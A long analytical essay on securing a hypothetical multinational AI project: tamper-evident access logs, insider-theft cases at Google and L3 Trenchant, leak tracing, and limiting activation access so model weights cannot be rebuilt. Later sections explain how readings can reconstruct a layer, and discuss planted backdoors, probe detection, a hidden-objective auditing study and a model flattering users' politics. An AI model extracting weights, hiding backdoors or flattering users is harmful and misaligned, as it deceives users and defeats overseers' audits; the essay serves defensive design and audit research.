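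Quotas for staff also achieve little once the members have released the finished model to their users. If a member had a million users who each received ten pages a day, it would collect 16 GB of answers in about 13 hours. The founding agreement could forbid training on those answers, but any such training would happen on the member's own territory, where the other seven could not inspect it. Quotas are therefore most useful for new versions that the members have not yet released.

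## Recording who has seen what

A query quota works only if the platform counts the answers each member's staff have read. With a fuller log, reviewers could see what a team already knows before answering its next question, and investigators could look for the source of a leaked document. Seven of the eight members would rely on a log kept on another state's territory, so they need a way to tell whether anyone has changed it.

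### What an entry holds

When the engineer submits her Polish-law job, the platform might write the following entry.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Time and number | 14 May, 10:42:07; entry 31,877 of the day |
| Person | Engineer 7, identified by a personal hardware key |
| Member state | State 4 |
| Compartment | Post-training |
| Objects read | None |
| Objects used | base-K7, polish-law-12, training code version 212, hidden settings version 58 |
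| Action | Train and test |
| Purpose | Task 90: errors on Polish law |
| Approval | Automatic, within her limits |
| Amount returned | 38 kB: loss curve, test scores, the reference law-M2 |

The entry lists the objects she read separately from those she only used, because otherwise someone reading the log would think she had seen the pretraining code. It also gives version numbers, since a setting she learned in May might no longer apply by August. Recording the purpose lets software compare what she opened with her task, and recording the member state lets it add up what all 40 of her colleagues have received.

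Some events need extra details:

| Event | Extra details to record |
|---|---|
| Reading a file | Which parts appeared on the screen, and for how long |
| Submitting a job | Every field the person filled in |
| Querying the model | Word fragments returned, and whether they included its reasoning |
| Exporting a file | A copy of the file, the reviewer's name and the decision |
| Administrator session | Every command and what it displayed |
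| Answering another compartment's question | The question, the answer and both people's names |
| Changing access rights or the logging itself | The old and new settings, and who approved the change |

The platform should also record refused requests, since a person who tries to open 20 forbidden files in an afternoon may be looking for a gap in the access controls. Administrator sessions are the hardest to record reliably, because administrators may control the machine that does the recording. The platform can send each command to a separate logging machine, run by different people, before carrying it out.

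The log needs little storage. If each of the 320 staff generates 300 entries a day, at 500 bytes each, it grows by 48 MB a day, or about 18 GB a year.

### Making the log hard to alter

The usual protection is a hash function, which turns any piece of data into a short fingerprint, typically 32 bytes long. Changing one letter of the data changes the fingerprint completely, and nobody knows a practical way to find different data with the same fingerprint. To chain the log, the platform computes each fingerprint from the new entry and the fingerprint before it:

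fingerprint of entry *n* = hash(fingerprint of entry *n* − 1, entry *n*)

If an administrator changes entry 5,000, its fingerprint and all later ones no longer match. But the administrator can recompute that day's remaining 91,000 fingerprints in about a second. The chain is therefore useful only if somebody else already holds a later fingerprint.

The cluster could send the log's newest fingerprint to all eight states every minute, which takes only 46 kB a day for each state. An administrator could then rewrite at most the last minute of the log without being detected. The states also need to compare fingerprints with one another, or the host could keep two versions of the log and show them to different members.

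Fingerprints can prove that someone changed the log, but they cannot restore the original. To preserve it, the project could store the log on write-once disks or tapes, which an intruder could not erase with software. The host could still take these away, so each member state should also hold a full copy at home. Sending one copy a day out of the cluster would use less than 6 per cent of the 10 kB-a-second cap, and the members could then duplicate it. They could encrypt the log and split the key, as they would for the weights, so that no state could read it alone.

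A chain also cannot show an event that the platform never recorded, so the program that guards the protected area should return a result only after the logging machine has confirmed the entry. Numbering the entries makes gaps visible, and an automatic entry every minute would show whether logging had stopped. The key servers in the eight capitals would keep their own records of every key they released. None of these records would show a host reading the weights directly from the hardware.

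### Who may read the log

Anyone who reads the whole log can learn a lot about the research. If the number of jobs using recorded speech rises from three to 90 in a month, the next model will probably be able to process speech. A competitor can also learn from failed jobs which ideas to skip.

The log also exposes people's habits. Someone with access could see who works at night, who has stopped getting results and whose requests reviewers keep refusing. An intelligence service could use this to choose whom to recruit. The project should therefore give each reader only a part:

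| Reader | What they may see |
|---|---|
| Staff member | Their own entries |
| Team leader | The team's computing time and failed jobs |
| Alarm software | The whole log, but it returns only alarms |
| Reviewer answering questions | What the team asking has already seen |
| Investigator | One person's entries, after approval by people from two member states |
| Member government | Fingerprints and an encrypted copy |

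A government should probably see its own staff's entries only when the project accuses one of those staff. Governments might reasonably ask for wider access, but one that wanted to collect the recipe could use the entries as a checklist of which parts its 40 people had covered and whom to ask about the rest. The platform should also record each time someone reads the log.

### Eleven months of uploads at Google

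A complete log is of little use if nobody searches it. Google was already logging file transfers when Linwei Ding, a software engineer there, began copying confidential files to a personal cloud account on 21 May 2022. Ding worked on software for Google's AI data centres and was authorised to see confidential information about them.

*United States of America v. Linwei Ding* (2024), the US Department of Justice's indictment, describes how Google limited its most sensitive files to employees whose work related to them, and how software and analysts regularly checked login and building-access records for signs of trouble. The uploads nevertheless continued until 2 May 2023. During that time a Chinese start-up offered Ding a job as its chief technology officer, and he spent five months in China. By the end of May he had founded his own company there.

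The first indictment cited more than 500 files, and the US Department of Justice raised the figure to more than 1,000 in February 2025. The trial evidence covered more than 2,000 pages, according to the department's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*. Those pages described Google's AI chips, the software that joins thousands of them into a supercomputer, and a custom network card. As plain text, 2,000 pages would be about 6 MB, which could be sent out in ten minutes under the 10 kB-a-second cap.

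Google first noticed a problem in December 2023, when Ding uploaded more files to a second account. On 8 December he told an investigator that he wanted the files as evidence of his own work, and he signed a statement saying he had deleted all his copies. On 29 December Google learned that he had presented himself to investors in Beijing as the head of a Chinese company. It then searched his network history and found the earlier uploads, which had begun 19 months before.

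The three weeks between the interview and the search mattered. The Justice Department says Ding downloaded the stolen material to his own computer less than two weeks before he resigned on 26 December, and so after the interview. If the investigator had searched his history on 8 December, Google might have had time to act. A joint project could make such a search automatic after any confirmed breach, however small. It would also need to keep its logs for years. If Google had kept only 12 months of history, it would have lost the records of the first seven months of uploads by the time it looked.

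Google also found from camera footage that Ding's badge had been scanned at his American office on days when he was in China. Logs record which account or badge was used, so the project has to make sure separately that the right person is using it.

In January 2026 a jury convicted Ding on seven counts of stealing trade secrets and seven of economic espionage. Judge Vince Chhabria threw out the espionage convictions in August but let the trade-secret convictions stand, as reported in Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026). He found too little evidence that Ding knew or intended that his conduct would benefit the Chinese government. On 1 September he sentenced Ding to a day less than 12 months in prison and two years of supervised release, and ordered him to pay more than $189,000 in restitution, according to NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei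 Ding?*. Ding was appealing his conviction as of 19 October, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*.

The overturned counts point to a problem that a joint project would share. Its logs could prove that an engineer had copied a file, but hardly ever that her government had told her to. It can also be hard to prove that a file was secret. Ding's lawyers said in a motion that the jury had found 97 of the 112 alleged trade secrets unproven, according to MLex's *Former Google AI engineer Ding seeks new trial* (2026). The project should therefore record an item's classification each time someone opens it, so that nobody has to argue about this years later.

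Logging may also deter theft, although nobody can count how many people it deters. It should work best on staff acting for themselves, who could lose their careers, and less well on those following their own government's orders, who have less to fear. Deterrence also depends on staff believing that someone reads the log, so the project could show each person a monthly summary of their own entries.

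### Telling thieves from busy colleagues

Software can search the log for unusual access every day, but it will also flag honest people. Suppose a larger project has 1,000 staff, two of whom are copying material, and a monthly test that flags 95 per cent of offenders and 1 per cent of everyone else.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying material | 1.9 | 0.1 | 2 |
| Honest | 10 | 988 | 998 |

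On average, the test raises about 12 alarms a month, and the share that are real is:

1.9 ÷ (1.9 + 10) ≈ 16 per cent

The test is accurate for each individual, but there are 499 honest people for every thief, so suspending everyone it flagged would lock out about five innocent colleagues for each guilty one. In a project with no thieves, every alarm would be false, and investigators might stop taking the alarms seriously after a year.

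A stricter threshold reduces false alarms but misses more thieves. If the test flagged only 0.1 per cent of honest staff and 60 per cent of thieves, it would raise 1.2 real alarms and one false alarm, so about 55 per cent of alarms would be real. But it would miss 40 per cent of thieves each month, compared with 5 per cent before.

Checking a second kind of evidence can help more than running the same test again next month, because an honest person with unusual work will tend to trigger the test again. For example, an investigator could compare each flagged person's files with their assigned tasks, which might explain eight of the ten false alarms in a few minutes each. That would leave about four people to examine closely, two of them probably guilty.

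The test should also compare each of the five people who investigate crashes with the other four and with their own past behaviour. They open files from all over the project, so comparing them with the example writers would flag them every month. The software should also add up access over long periods. Ding's 1,000 files average about three a day over the 11 months of uploads, a rate that might not look unusual on any one day.

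A member state's staff would be much harder to catch if they read only what their work required and reported it home, because their log entries would look almost exactly like those of honest colleagues. If the test flagged only 5 per cent of such staff each month, two of them would cause an average of 0.1 real alarms a month alongside the same ten false ones, so only about one alarm in 100 would be real. Detection is therefore useful against staff who open material their jobs don't require, but the compartments have to limit what everyone else can report.

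### Tracing a leak through marked copies

If a confidential summary turns up in a newspaper or at a rival company, the log may list 60 people who had opened it. To narrow this down, the platform can give each reader a slightly different copy. It uses either "about a fifth" or "roughly 20 per cent" in one place, and either "because" or "since" in another. Nine such places give 512 combinations, enough to give each of the 320 staff a different one. The platform records which combination each person received, and an investigator compares the leaked text with that list.

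Rewording the text removes this kind of mark. Marks in the spacing or layout are even easier to remove, because retyping the text is enough. The platform also has to choose alternative wordings that mean the same thing, or two engineers may work from different instructions.

Two readers who compare their copies can see where the wording differs, and by mixing the two versions they could produce a copy that points to an innocent third person. Mathematicians have designed codes that still identify at least one member of such a group, but the number of places where the wording varies has to grow with roughly the square of the group's size. A code that works against a team of 40 needs about 400 times as many of these places as one that works against a pair, and a two-page summary is too short to contain that many.

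Even an intact mark shows only which copy was leaked, not who leaked it, since a colleague may have photographed someone else's screen. The project also has to guard the list of marks, because anyone who has it could make a leak look like another person's by using their mark.

Marked copies are most useful when somebody publishes or sells a document. If a member state kept the document in a government office, the others would have no copy to compare. If its engineers used the idea in a new model, the mark would be lost, because the model would not contain the document's wording.

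### When the suspect's own state sits on the board

A theft at L3 Trenchant, an American defence contractor that builds hacking tools for the US government and its allies, shows what can happen when the wrong person runs an inquiry. From April 2022 to August 2025 Peter Williams, a manager at the company, stole at least eight components and sold them to a Russian broker, according to the US Department of Justice's *Former General Manager for U.S. Defense Contractor Sentenced to 87 Months*. He received $1.3 million and kept selling after the FBI had interviewed him.

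In October 2024 the FBI warned Trenchant that some of its tools had reached a foreign broker. The company opened an internal investigation and had Williams, whom it had just promoted to general manager, oversee it. He could also view all the activity and logs on the secure network, according to Kim Zetter's *The Sad Decline of Trenchant Exec Who Had Everything* in Zetter Zero Day. At the end of the investigation, the company dismissed one of his subordinates. Prosecutors said Williams stood by while the man took the blame.

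Trenchant could have avoided this by giving the inquiry to someone outside management. A joint project has no such outsider by default, because every member state sits on its board. The suspect's state could warn him, delay the inquiry or threaten to withdraw its money. The other seven states might be too quick to blame him, especially if they wanted his government out of the project.

The founding agreement could deal with some of this before anyone is under suspicion:

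1. The project employs permanent investigators on long contracts, and no single member can dismiss them.
2. Two investigators, neither from the suspect's state, can open his part of the log without asking the board.
3. They preserve the evidence before telling anyone, and check it against the fingerprints that all eight states hold.
4. The suspect's state then sends an observer, who can see all the evidence and question it but cannot stop the inquiry.
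5. A panel from the other states, excluding the host if its own staff are involved, decides whether to remove the suspect's access.

The fingerprints also protect the suspect. If someone tried to add a false entry to last month's log, the suspect's government could use the fingerprints it holds to prove that the log had been changed. They would not protect him if somebody else had used his account at the time, so the observer should also ask how the platform identified him.

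Removing access is probably the strongest penalty the project could impose by itself. A criminal case would normally fall to the host state's police and courts, and the other members may not want the host to be able to arrest their researchers. But if those researchers had immunity, a thief could go home without being arrested. The project could compromise by requiring each state to promise to prosecute its own citizens on the project's evidence, although a state that had ordered a theft would be unlikely to keep that promise.

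### From the log to an exposure record

The log can also tell the project what a team knows when nobody has done anything wrong. An exposure record is the list, drawn from the access logs, of what a given person or national team has been able to see. A few lines of the record for the team of 40 might read:

| Item | How the team could see it | What to assume |
|---|---|---|
| Share of Polish text in pretraining | Written answer, 12 March | The team knows it |
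| Default learning rate | Calculation from the results of 31 jobs | The team probably knows it |
| Activations for 4,000 test questions | Five investigators read them | The team knows what they revealed |
| Pretraining code | Jobs used it; two error reports displayed 14 lines | The team knows those lines |
| Plans for the next model | No entry | Nothing from the log |

The record includes the learning rate because the team could work it out from loss curves, even though nobody opened it. Software could not find every such case, so a reviewer who knows the recipe would have to add the ones it misses.

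The project needs to combine the records of everyone in a team. If each of the 40 people opened a random 5 per cent of a compartment's files, together they would have seen about 87 per cent of them. If they divided the files up deliberately, 20 people could see them all. Managers could check the combined record before moving someone to a new compartment. When a member withdraws, the others could use the combined record to decide which secrets to replace.

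An exposure record can overstate what people know, because it shows what they opened, not what they understood or remembered. Unless the platform also records viewing time, an engineer who opens a 200-page design document for ten seconds gets the same entry as one who studies it all afternoon. Viewing time can also be an overestimate, since a document may stay open while its reader is away.

The record can also be incomplete, because the conversations and visible screens that Brass-Gershovich and colleagues warn about aren't logged. An expert may learn more from one remark in a corridor than a newcomer does from a whole folder. The project could ask staff to note technical meetings with other compartments, but they would forget some and could hide others. It is therefore safer to assume that a team knows everything in its record, and to treat a missing entry as weak evidence that it doesn't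 know something, particularly if its members share a canteen with people who do.

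## Inspecting activations without holding the weights

The exposure record for the team of 40 includes the activations that the five investigators read for 4,000 test questions. These could be harmless or amount to a copy of part of the model, depending on where in the model the investigators took the readings and how many numbers they received.

### Why researchers look inside

Suppose the improved model keeps citing a Polish limitation period that parliament changed two years ago. Its answers don't show whether it never learned the new rule or learned it and fails to use it. The investigators can look for the difference with a probe, a small classifier that works on activations. They collect activations for questions about repealed rules and about current ones. They then fit a coefficient *c* for each of the 25,600 activations *h* in one layer's list, so that the score is high for one group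 and low for the other:

score = *c*₁*h*₁ + *c*₂*h*₂ + … + *c*₂₅₆₀₀*h*₂₅₆₀₀

If the probe also sorts new questions correctly, that layer distinguishes repealed law from current law.

The model may still not use that information, so researchers also alter activations. In activation patching, they run the model on a question it answers correctly and on a similar one it gets wrong. They copy one layer's activations from the successful run into the failing run and see whether the answer changes. If it does, the layer probably carries something the failing run lacked. They can test a possible fix similarly, by adding a set of numbers to the activations and checking the new answers before using chips to retrain the model.

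Ordinary tests are likely to miss a backdoor, which is a trained response to a trigger that testers are unlikely to type. In a joint project, one member's team could plant a backdoor through its training examples, so the other seven members would want somebody to inspect the model's internals. In 2024 researchers at Anthropic found that simple probes could detect almost perfectly when a backdoored model was about to misbehave. But the researchers had planted the backdoors themselves, and one designed to evade probes might be harder to find.

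### Sending the experiment to the weights

None of this requires the researcher to hold the weights. The National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF), an American service for studying large open models, keeps them on its own machines and runs experiments that researchers send in. Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus and colleagues (2024), in *NNsight and NDIF*, described the original procedure:

1. The researcher uses a programming library called nnsight to write an experiment. It specifies which activations to read or change, and which results to send back.
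2. The library turns the experiment into a list of linked operations and sends the list to the service.
3. The service passes it to machines that have already loaded the model. If the model is too big for one chip, each chip receives the whole list but holds only a slice of the weights.
4. The machines run the model and carry out the researcher's operations at the chosen points.
5. The researcher's computer downloads the requested results.

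Everything else stays on the cluster. After a patching experiment, for example, the service can calculate how much the correct answer's score changed and return only that number. Petals, an earlier system, sends activations to the user's computer for editing and back. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues found this much slower, and in a joint project it would also expose every activation involved.

NDIF is now in regular service. NDIF's *The Fabric* offers free access to researchers who have a US affiliation or collaborator, with a browser version for people who don't want to write code. NDIF's *Unlock the mysteries inside large-scale AI* lists models including Llama-3.1-405B, which has 405 billion weights, and users can ask for other models and checkpoints. The nnsight library is still under development. PyPI's *nnsight*, the library's page on the public index of Python software, lists version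 0.8.4, signed on 23 November 2026.

Reading activations need not slow a model down much. In a test by its developers, *vLLM-Lens*, another inspection tool, ran about 20 per cent slower than the same software without any readings. They had tuned the tool for the cluster they tested it on, so the slowdown may be greater elsewhere.

A joint project couldn't use NDIF unchanged, because the service has no secret weights to protect. The project page for *NNsight and NDIF* lists the model's parameters among the things users can access. Users work on a copy, which prevents one researcher from damaging the model for everyone else but doesn't keep the weights secret. The joint project would have to reject any request that returned weights or values computed from weights alone.

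A list of operations makes this easier because the platform can check it before running anything, whereas arbitrary code would be much harder to check. Garçon, an older tool that Anthropic built for its own staff, allowed arbitrary code and needed a separate running copy of the model for each user.

The original design also reveals the architecture. Before sending an experiment, the researcher downloads an outline of the model with the names and dimensions of its layers but not the weights. This lets her catch many mistakes on her own computer, but the investigators are supposed to get only a summary of the architecture. The platform could instead give them a few neutrally named points where they can read activations, and a small open model for practice. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) describes a similar proposal for outside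 auditors, who would develop their tests on a mock model before the developer ran them on the real one.

### How many readings fix a layer

A platform that hides the weight files but returns any activation on request can still give the weights away. Much of a language model consists of linear layers, in which every output is a weighted sum of the inputs. With two inputs and one output, the calculation is:

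output = *a* × first input + *b* × second input

If inputs of 1 and 1 give an output of 5, many values of *a* and *b* are possible. If inputs of 1 and 2 then give 7, *b* must be 2 and *a* must be 3.

The same counting applies to full-sized layers. A linear layer with 8,192 inputs and 8,192 outputs has about 67 million weights. Each reading of all its inputs and outputs gives 8,192 equations, so 8,192 readings give as many equations as there are weights. These readings determine all the weights if their inputs are independent, meaning that no reading's inputs are a weighted sum of the other readings' inputs. At two bytes per number, the readings take up about 268 MB. In the example model, a linear layer with 25,600 inputs and 25,600 outputs has 655 million weights, and the 25,600 readings needed would take up 2.6 GB.

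At that point, the effect is the same as handing over the layer. But the count is only a guide for setting limits, and several things make the layer harder to copy in practice. Rounding makes the result less accurate, particularly when the inputs are nearly alike. If the second reading had used inputs of 1 and 1.01, the output would have been 5.02. A platform that rounded to one decimal place would have returned 5.0 both times, and *b* would have appeared to be 0.

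Activations for ordinary text tend to vary mainly in a limited number of directions, so 8,192 word fragments supply far fewer than 8,192 independent readings. This gives limited protection, because a thief may not need the other directions. If nearly all the variation lay in 1,000 directions, about 1,000 well-chosen readings, or 33 MB, could be enough to imitate the layer on ordinary text. The project should therefore set its limit well below the full 8,192 readings.

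Models also contain nonlinear steps, which are not weighted sums. If several of these steps lie between two reading points, the simple equations no longer apply, and a thief would probably have to train an imitation instead. The platform should avoid offering readings from both sides of a single linear layer.

Casper and colleagues also warn, without giving a calculation, that someone may be able to reconstruct a layer's weights from activations multiplied by those weights. They consider sharing a small subset of the weights unlikely to be a serious risk. A ban on exporting weight files is therefore not enough by itself to protect the weights.

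The exposure record should list the reading points and the amount of data returned, not just the number of questions. If the 4,000 test questions average 50 word fragments each, they produce 200,000 full readings at one point, nearly eight times the 25,600 needed for a layer of that width. Together with readings from the other side of the layer, these might be enough to reproduce most of what it does. If the investigators saw only one probe score per question, they received 4,000 numbers and the layer is safe.

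Copying the whole model this way would take about a century, compared with 24 days for one layer. The model has as many weights as about 1,500 of these layers, so the readings would come to some 4 TB, and the team can use only an eighth of the 10 kB-a-second egress limit.

### What outputs alone have given away

Researchers have also recovered parts of models without any internal readings. In 2016 Florian Tramèr and colleagues copied simple models behind commercial prediction services, some of them almost exactly, using only the services' answers. In 2020 cryptographers recovered a small neural network of about 100,000 weights from very precise outputs.

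Language models are much larger, and nobody has publicly recovered a whole frontier model in this way. But in 2024 Nicholas Carlini and colleagues extracted the final layer of two older OpenAI models for less than $20, which also revealed the models' unpublished width. They needed information about word probabilities, not just the finished text. Providers then restricted what their services returned.

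The final layer is a small part of a model. If the example model has a vocabulary of 100,000 word fragments, this layer has about 2.6 billion weights, or 0.25 per cent of the total. Detailed probabilities can also reveal the architecture, which matters more in practice for a joint project. The engineers' own loss functions need only the probability of each target fragment, so the platform can keep all the other probabilities on the cluster.

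### Five forms of access

The project can choose how much of the model's internals each experiment returns.

| Form of access | What comes back in the example | Research it permits | What it can reveal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summary statistics | A few numbers for a whole set of texts | Watching for unstable training; comparing versions | Little, if the platform chooses the statistics |
| Scores from an approved probe | One number per text | Testing for a known concept or fault | Whether the model represents that concept |
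| Selected activations | Perhaps 100 numbers per word fragment | Following a known pattern through different texts | Parts of neighbouring layers, after many readings |
| Full activations | 25,600 numbers per word fragment at each reading point | Searching for unknown patterns; designing new probes | The model's width, nearby layers and much of the input text |
| Gradients | 25,600 numbers per word fragment, or 655 million for one layer's weights | Tracing an answer to its causes; searching for inputs that make the model fail | Layers, training text and changes to the weights |

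Summary statistics are safe only if they are very short. Averaging activations over 10,000 texts doesn't protect the weights, because the average output of a linear layer is still the layer's weights applied to the average input. The average therefore gives the same kind of equation as a single reading, and averaging can even remove some of the rounding error. The platform could report the average size of a layer's activations, which is one number, but should treat a list of 25,600 averages as a full reading.

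Probe scores have a similar loophole. If the investigators could choose the coefficients, they could set one to 1 and the rest to 0, and the score would be a raw activation. With 25,600 such probes, they could read the whole list of activations. The platform should therefore fit the probe itself, using labelled examples from the investigators, and keep the coefficients sealed. It could also round the scores and limit the number of different probes per text. The investigators would still learn what they wanted to know about repealed statutes.

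How much selected activations reveal about the weights depends largely on which ones the platform releases together. If it returns all of a linear layer's inputs and only 100 of its outputs, enough readings would determine the roughly 2.6 million weights behind those outputs. Releasing 100 numbers from only the inputs or only the outputs reveals much less. Researchers can work well with selected activations once they know which ones matter, but they usually need full activations to find that out.

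Full activations also reveal much of the text the model is processing, so the project should not provide activations for sealed material such as the older pretraining text or another team's final test questions. Public text or the investigators' own prompts would be enough for most experiments.

Gradients need the tightest control of the five, partly because someone with an old checkpoint could use gradients for the weights to keep it up to date. Since 2019 researchers have also reconstructed training images and text from gradients. A gradient for the activations, which shows how changing each activation would affect the loss, is much smaller but still reveals information about the weights. It also becomes a set of weighted sums as it passes backwards through a linear layer, so readings from both sides of the layer give equations for its weights.

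Letting researchers change activations creates another risk. A researcher who can set a layer's inputs to any values can make those inputs independent, which removes one of the main obstacles to copying the layer. The platform could restrict edits to a few kinds, such as copying activations from another run. It should refuse requests that let a researcher both choose a layer's inputs freely and read all of its outputs.

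### RUSI's ratings

In *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026) tried to match types of access with their security risks. They wrote the report for RUSI, a British defence and security institute, after three workshops and consultations with 39 experts. Google supported the work. The report covers outside evaluators of closed commercial models and excludes government regulators, so we can apply it to national staff only by inference.

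The resulting matrix has a row for each type of access and a column for each risk. A high rating means that the access is a primary way to carry out the attack, and a medium one that it helps meaningfully. These are some of the ratings:

| Type of access | Stealing the model | Learning how to rebuild it | Tampering with it | Getting round its safeguards | Accidental exposure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
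| Asking questions | Medium | Low | Not applicable | High | Low |
| Reading the internals | High | Medium | Not applicable | Medium | High |
| Changing the internals | Medium | Not applicable | High | High | Medium |
| Seeing the training data | Not applicable | High | Medium | Low | High |

The matrix supports protecting the recipe separately from the weights, since access to training data rates higher than access to the model's internals for rebuilding the model. But it is too coarse to settle who may read activations, because the row for reading internals covers both activations and weights, and its high rating for theft is mainly due to direct copying of weights. Access to one probe score per question carries far less risk of theft.

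The row for changing internals has a similar problem, because it groups together fine-tuning, removing safety controls and editing activations. An edit in a patching experiment disappears when the run ends, whereas fine-tuning produces a different model. A joint project would need separate rows for temporary edits and permanent changes. Hurel and colleagues call their ratings indicative and expect others to revise them.

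Their three access levels are closer to what the project needs. Level 1 allows only question-and-answer access and basic documentation. Level 2 adds access to things such as selected activations, word probabilities and fine-tuning. Level 3 gives access to everything, including the weights. The investigators would get level 2 access, though the project could withhold parts of it.

Two of the report's suggested controls fit a joint project especially well: giving each evaluator an interface limited to the task, and reviewing patterns in their requests. A single request for activations may look innocent even when a month of requests adds up to most of a layer. Like the query quotas, the review should treat all five investigators as a group.

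### Whether audits need internal access

An audit is a check of a model by people who did not build it. Casper and colleagues argue that auditors who can only ask the model questions will miss faults. There are far too many possible inputs to test, so auditors have to guess which ones matter, and they may never try the one that triggers a backdoor. They also can't tell whether a good answer comes from the model or from a filter placed around it. A developer who knows the tests can correct the model's answers to them without fixing the underlying fault.

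Asking the model to explain itself doesn't solve this, because its explanation may not match the process that produced the answer. Casper and colleagues give the example of a model that flatters its users' politics. Auditors who can only question the model can look for biased replies, but they can't try every conversation. With internal access, they could test whether a classifier can identify the user as conservative or liberal from the activations. If no classifier could, that would be stronger evidence that the model doesn't adjust its answers to the user's politics.

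This test is more useful in principle than in practice. A capable model will probably represent what a user has just said about politics, even if it treats everyone alike. If the classifier fails, it may have been too simple, or the auditors may have looked in the wrong layer. Casper and colleagues acknowledge that such methods are imperfect and that analyzing large models thoroughly remains an open problem.

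*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) replies that auditors should at least be able to query the model. Such tests show how the system behaves, work on any type of model and avoid some of the risks of deeper access. The paper leaves open when auditors need more. It therefore disagrees with Casper and colleagues less than their title suggests, since query access can be necessary without being sufficient.

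Casper and colleagues also report evidence that weakens their case for internal access in some kinds of testing. Researchers found several of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 by developing them on open models and then trying them on the closed ones. Attacks that use only a language model's answers to questions can also compete with attacks that use its internals. For finding prompts that defeat a model's safeguards, an open model and a large query quota may be nearly as good as access to activations. They would be much less help in finding a backdoor that exists only in the project's model.

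In 2025 Anthropic trained a model with a hidden objective and asked four teams to discover it. The three teams with access to the weights and training data succeeded, while the fourth, which could only query the model, failed. One failed team is weak evidence, and the training data may have helped the others as much as access to the model's internals did. Still, the result supports Casper and colleagues on deliberately planted faults, the kind that matters most here.

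Their remedy, "de facto white-box access", would also keep the weights secret, because auditors would run any internal test through an interface that never hands over the weights. They concede that nobody has fully worked out how to make such an interface flexible, comprehensive and secure at once. The layer count is one reason this is hard, since an unrestricted choice of tests would include tests that copy a layer.

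### What the team could still study

The post-training team could do most of its work on the model's internals with probe scores and short summaries. The team usually starts with a known problem, such as the model's handling of repealed statutes, and wants to know which versions of the model have it. Patching can also continue almost unchanged, because the activations never have to leave the cluster. The investigators could ask for the same patch at 20 reading points and receive 20 numbers showing how much each changed the answer. They could use these numbers to help them decide where to look next without seeing any activations.

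Work that uses huge numbers of activations would have to run inside the protected area anyway. Researchers often train a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks activations down into patterns that people can interpret. Training one on activations for a billion word fragments at one reading point would require 51 TB of data, which would take more than 160 years to export under the cap. The platform could train the autoencoder itself and return a score for each pattern, with examples from public text. It would have to keep the autoencoder sealed, because the autoencoder's weights describe the model's activations in detail.

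Investigators can use gradients on the same terms to search for inputs that make the model fail. The platform computes the gradients, uses them to refine a candidate input and returns only the final input. This input may show others how to defeat the model's safeguards, so an investigator should get it only if her task includes repairing that fault.

Open-ended exploration would suffer most. An investigator who doesn't yet know what is wrong tends to plot activations, notice something odd and change the next experiment within minutes. She can't do this with a fixed set of probes, and she can't write a good probe for a fault that nobody has imagined. She could practise on an open model, but the fault might not exist there. The five investigators could have an allowance of full activations, say 250 readings per reading point for each version of the model. That is about 1 per cent of the full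 count for a layer, though it would cover a larger share of the directions that ordinary text uses. All five should draw on the same allowance, and closely related versions should share one, because their weights are almost the same.

Some interpretability research tries to explain exactly how a layer performs a calculation, which usually requires reading the layer's weights. No restricted form of access to activations can replace this. Members that want their staff to do such research would have to let them use open models or appoint them to a small group with access to the project model's weights.

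The project probably needs such a group for audits in any case, because a fixed menu of probes is weakest at finding deliberate backdoors. Casper and colleagues suggest that auditors with full access could work in a secure room at the developer's site, and point to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which employs over 300 inspectors from about 80 countries. A joint project could manage with perhaps six auditors from different member states, working in pairs on machines with no outside connection. They would report each fault to the team fixing it but keep the readings in the room.

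## Debugging runs and reading code

Investigators have less choice about where to look when they debug a training run than when they inspect a model's activations, because the fault may be in anything the job used, including the sealed components.

Suppose the team of 40 is training its model on several million court judgments, using 2,000 chips and taking a step every 12 seconds. After nearly six days, at step 41,000, the loss jumps from 1.6 to 2.9. The typical probability the model assigns to the correct next fragment has fallen from about 20 per cent to 5.5 per cent. The run had restarted 80 minutes earlier, at step 40,600, with version 213 of the sealed training code and three replacement machines.

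### Evidence for each cause

Bad data, a numerical error, a faulty chip or the new code could each explain the jump.

| Cause | Evidence for it | What the team may see | What stays hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad data | The jump returns whenever the run reaches the same batch | Its own examples in the batch, with the loss on each | The older text mixed in |
| Numerical error | Gradients or activations grow for many steps beforehand, or a result is too large for the number format | The gradient's length; whether any number overflowed | The layer concerned; the number formats |
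| Faulty chip | One machine gets a different answer to the same calculation | The fact that the platform replaced a machine | The division of the model among chips |
| Code change | The jump disappears with the old version | Version numbers and the time of the change | The changed lines |

The timing is weak evidence, because the restart changed both the code and some of the machines. Wan, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance*, describe this ambiguity as a regular problem at the Chinese company behind TikTok. Over three months they counted about 55,000 interruptions to its training jobs. In 148 of these, the loss or another value became NaN ("not a number"), which results from an undefined calculation such as zero divided by zero. Of four such cases in large jobs in one month, the infrastructure caused three and the user's code caused one.

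Skipping a batch can stop the loss from jumping even when nothing is wrong with the text. Google saw the loss jump about 20 times while training PaLM, a language model it described in 2022. Each time, its engineers went back about 100 steps and skipped a few hundred batches, and the jump didn't return. But the loss also didn't jump when they trained on the same batches from a different checkpoint. The batches had caused jumps only in combination with the model's state at the time. The team might therefore read every judgment in its batch and find nothing odd.

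Numerical errors often give warning. Meta trained its OPT-175B model in a 16-bit format that could not hold numbers above 65,504. The software multiplied the loss by a scale factor so that tiny gradients would not round to zero, and reduced the factor whenever a number overflowed. In 2022 Meta reported that jumps in the loss coincided with the factor collapsing towards zero and with a surge in the last layer's activations. The engineers restarted from checkpoints saved before the factor collapsed. A joint project could show the team both measurements, since each is a single number per step.

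Faulty chips are harder to recognise because they can produce wrong results without any error message, which is called silent data corruption. A controlled study by Altenbernd, Wiesner and Kao, *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training* (2026), found that this corruption could cause NaNs, brief jumps in the loss and lasting changes to the weights. *TrainSDC* (2026) describes experiments with deliberately injected errors, in which the size of a jump in the loss was a poor guide to the damage. Errors in the part of the attention mechanism that decides which earlier words matter did more lasting harm than errors elsewhere that caused larger jumps.

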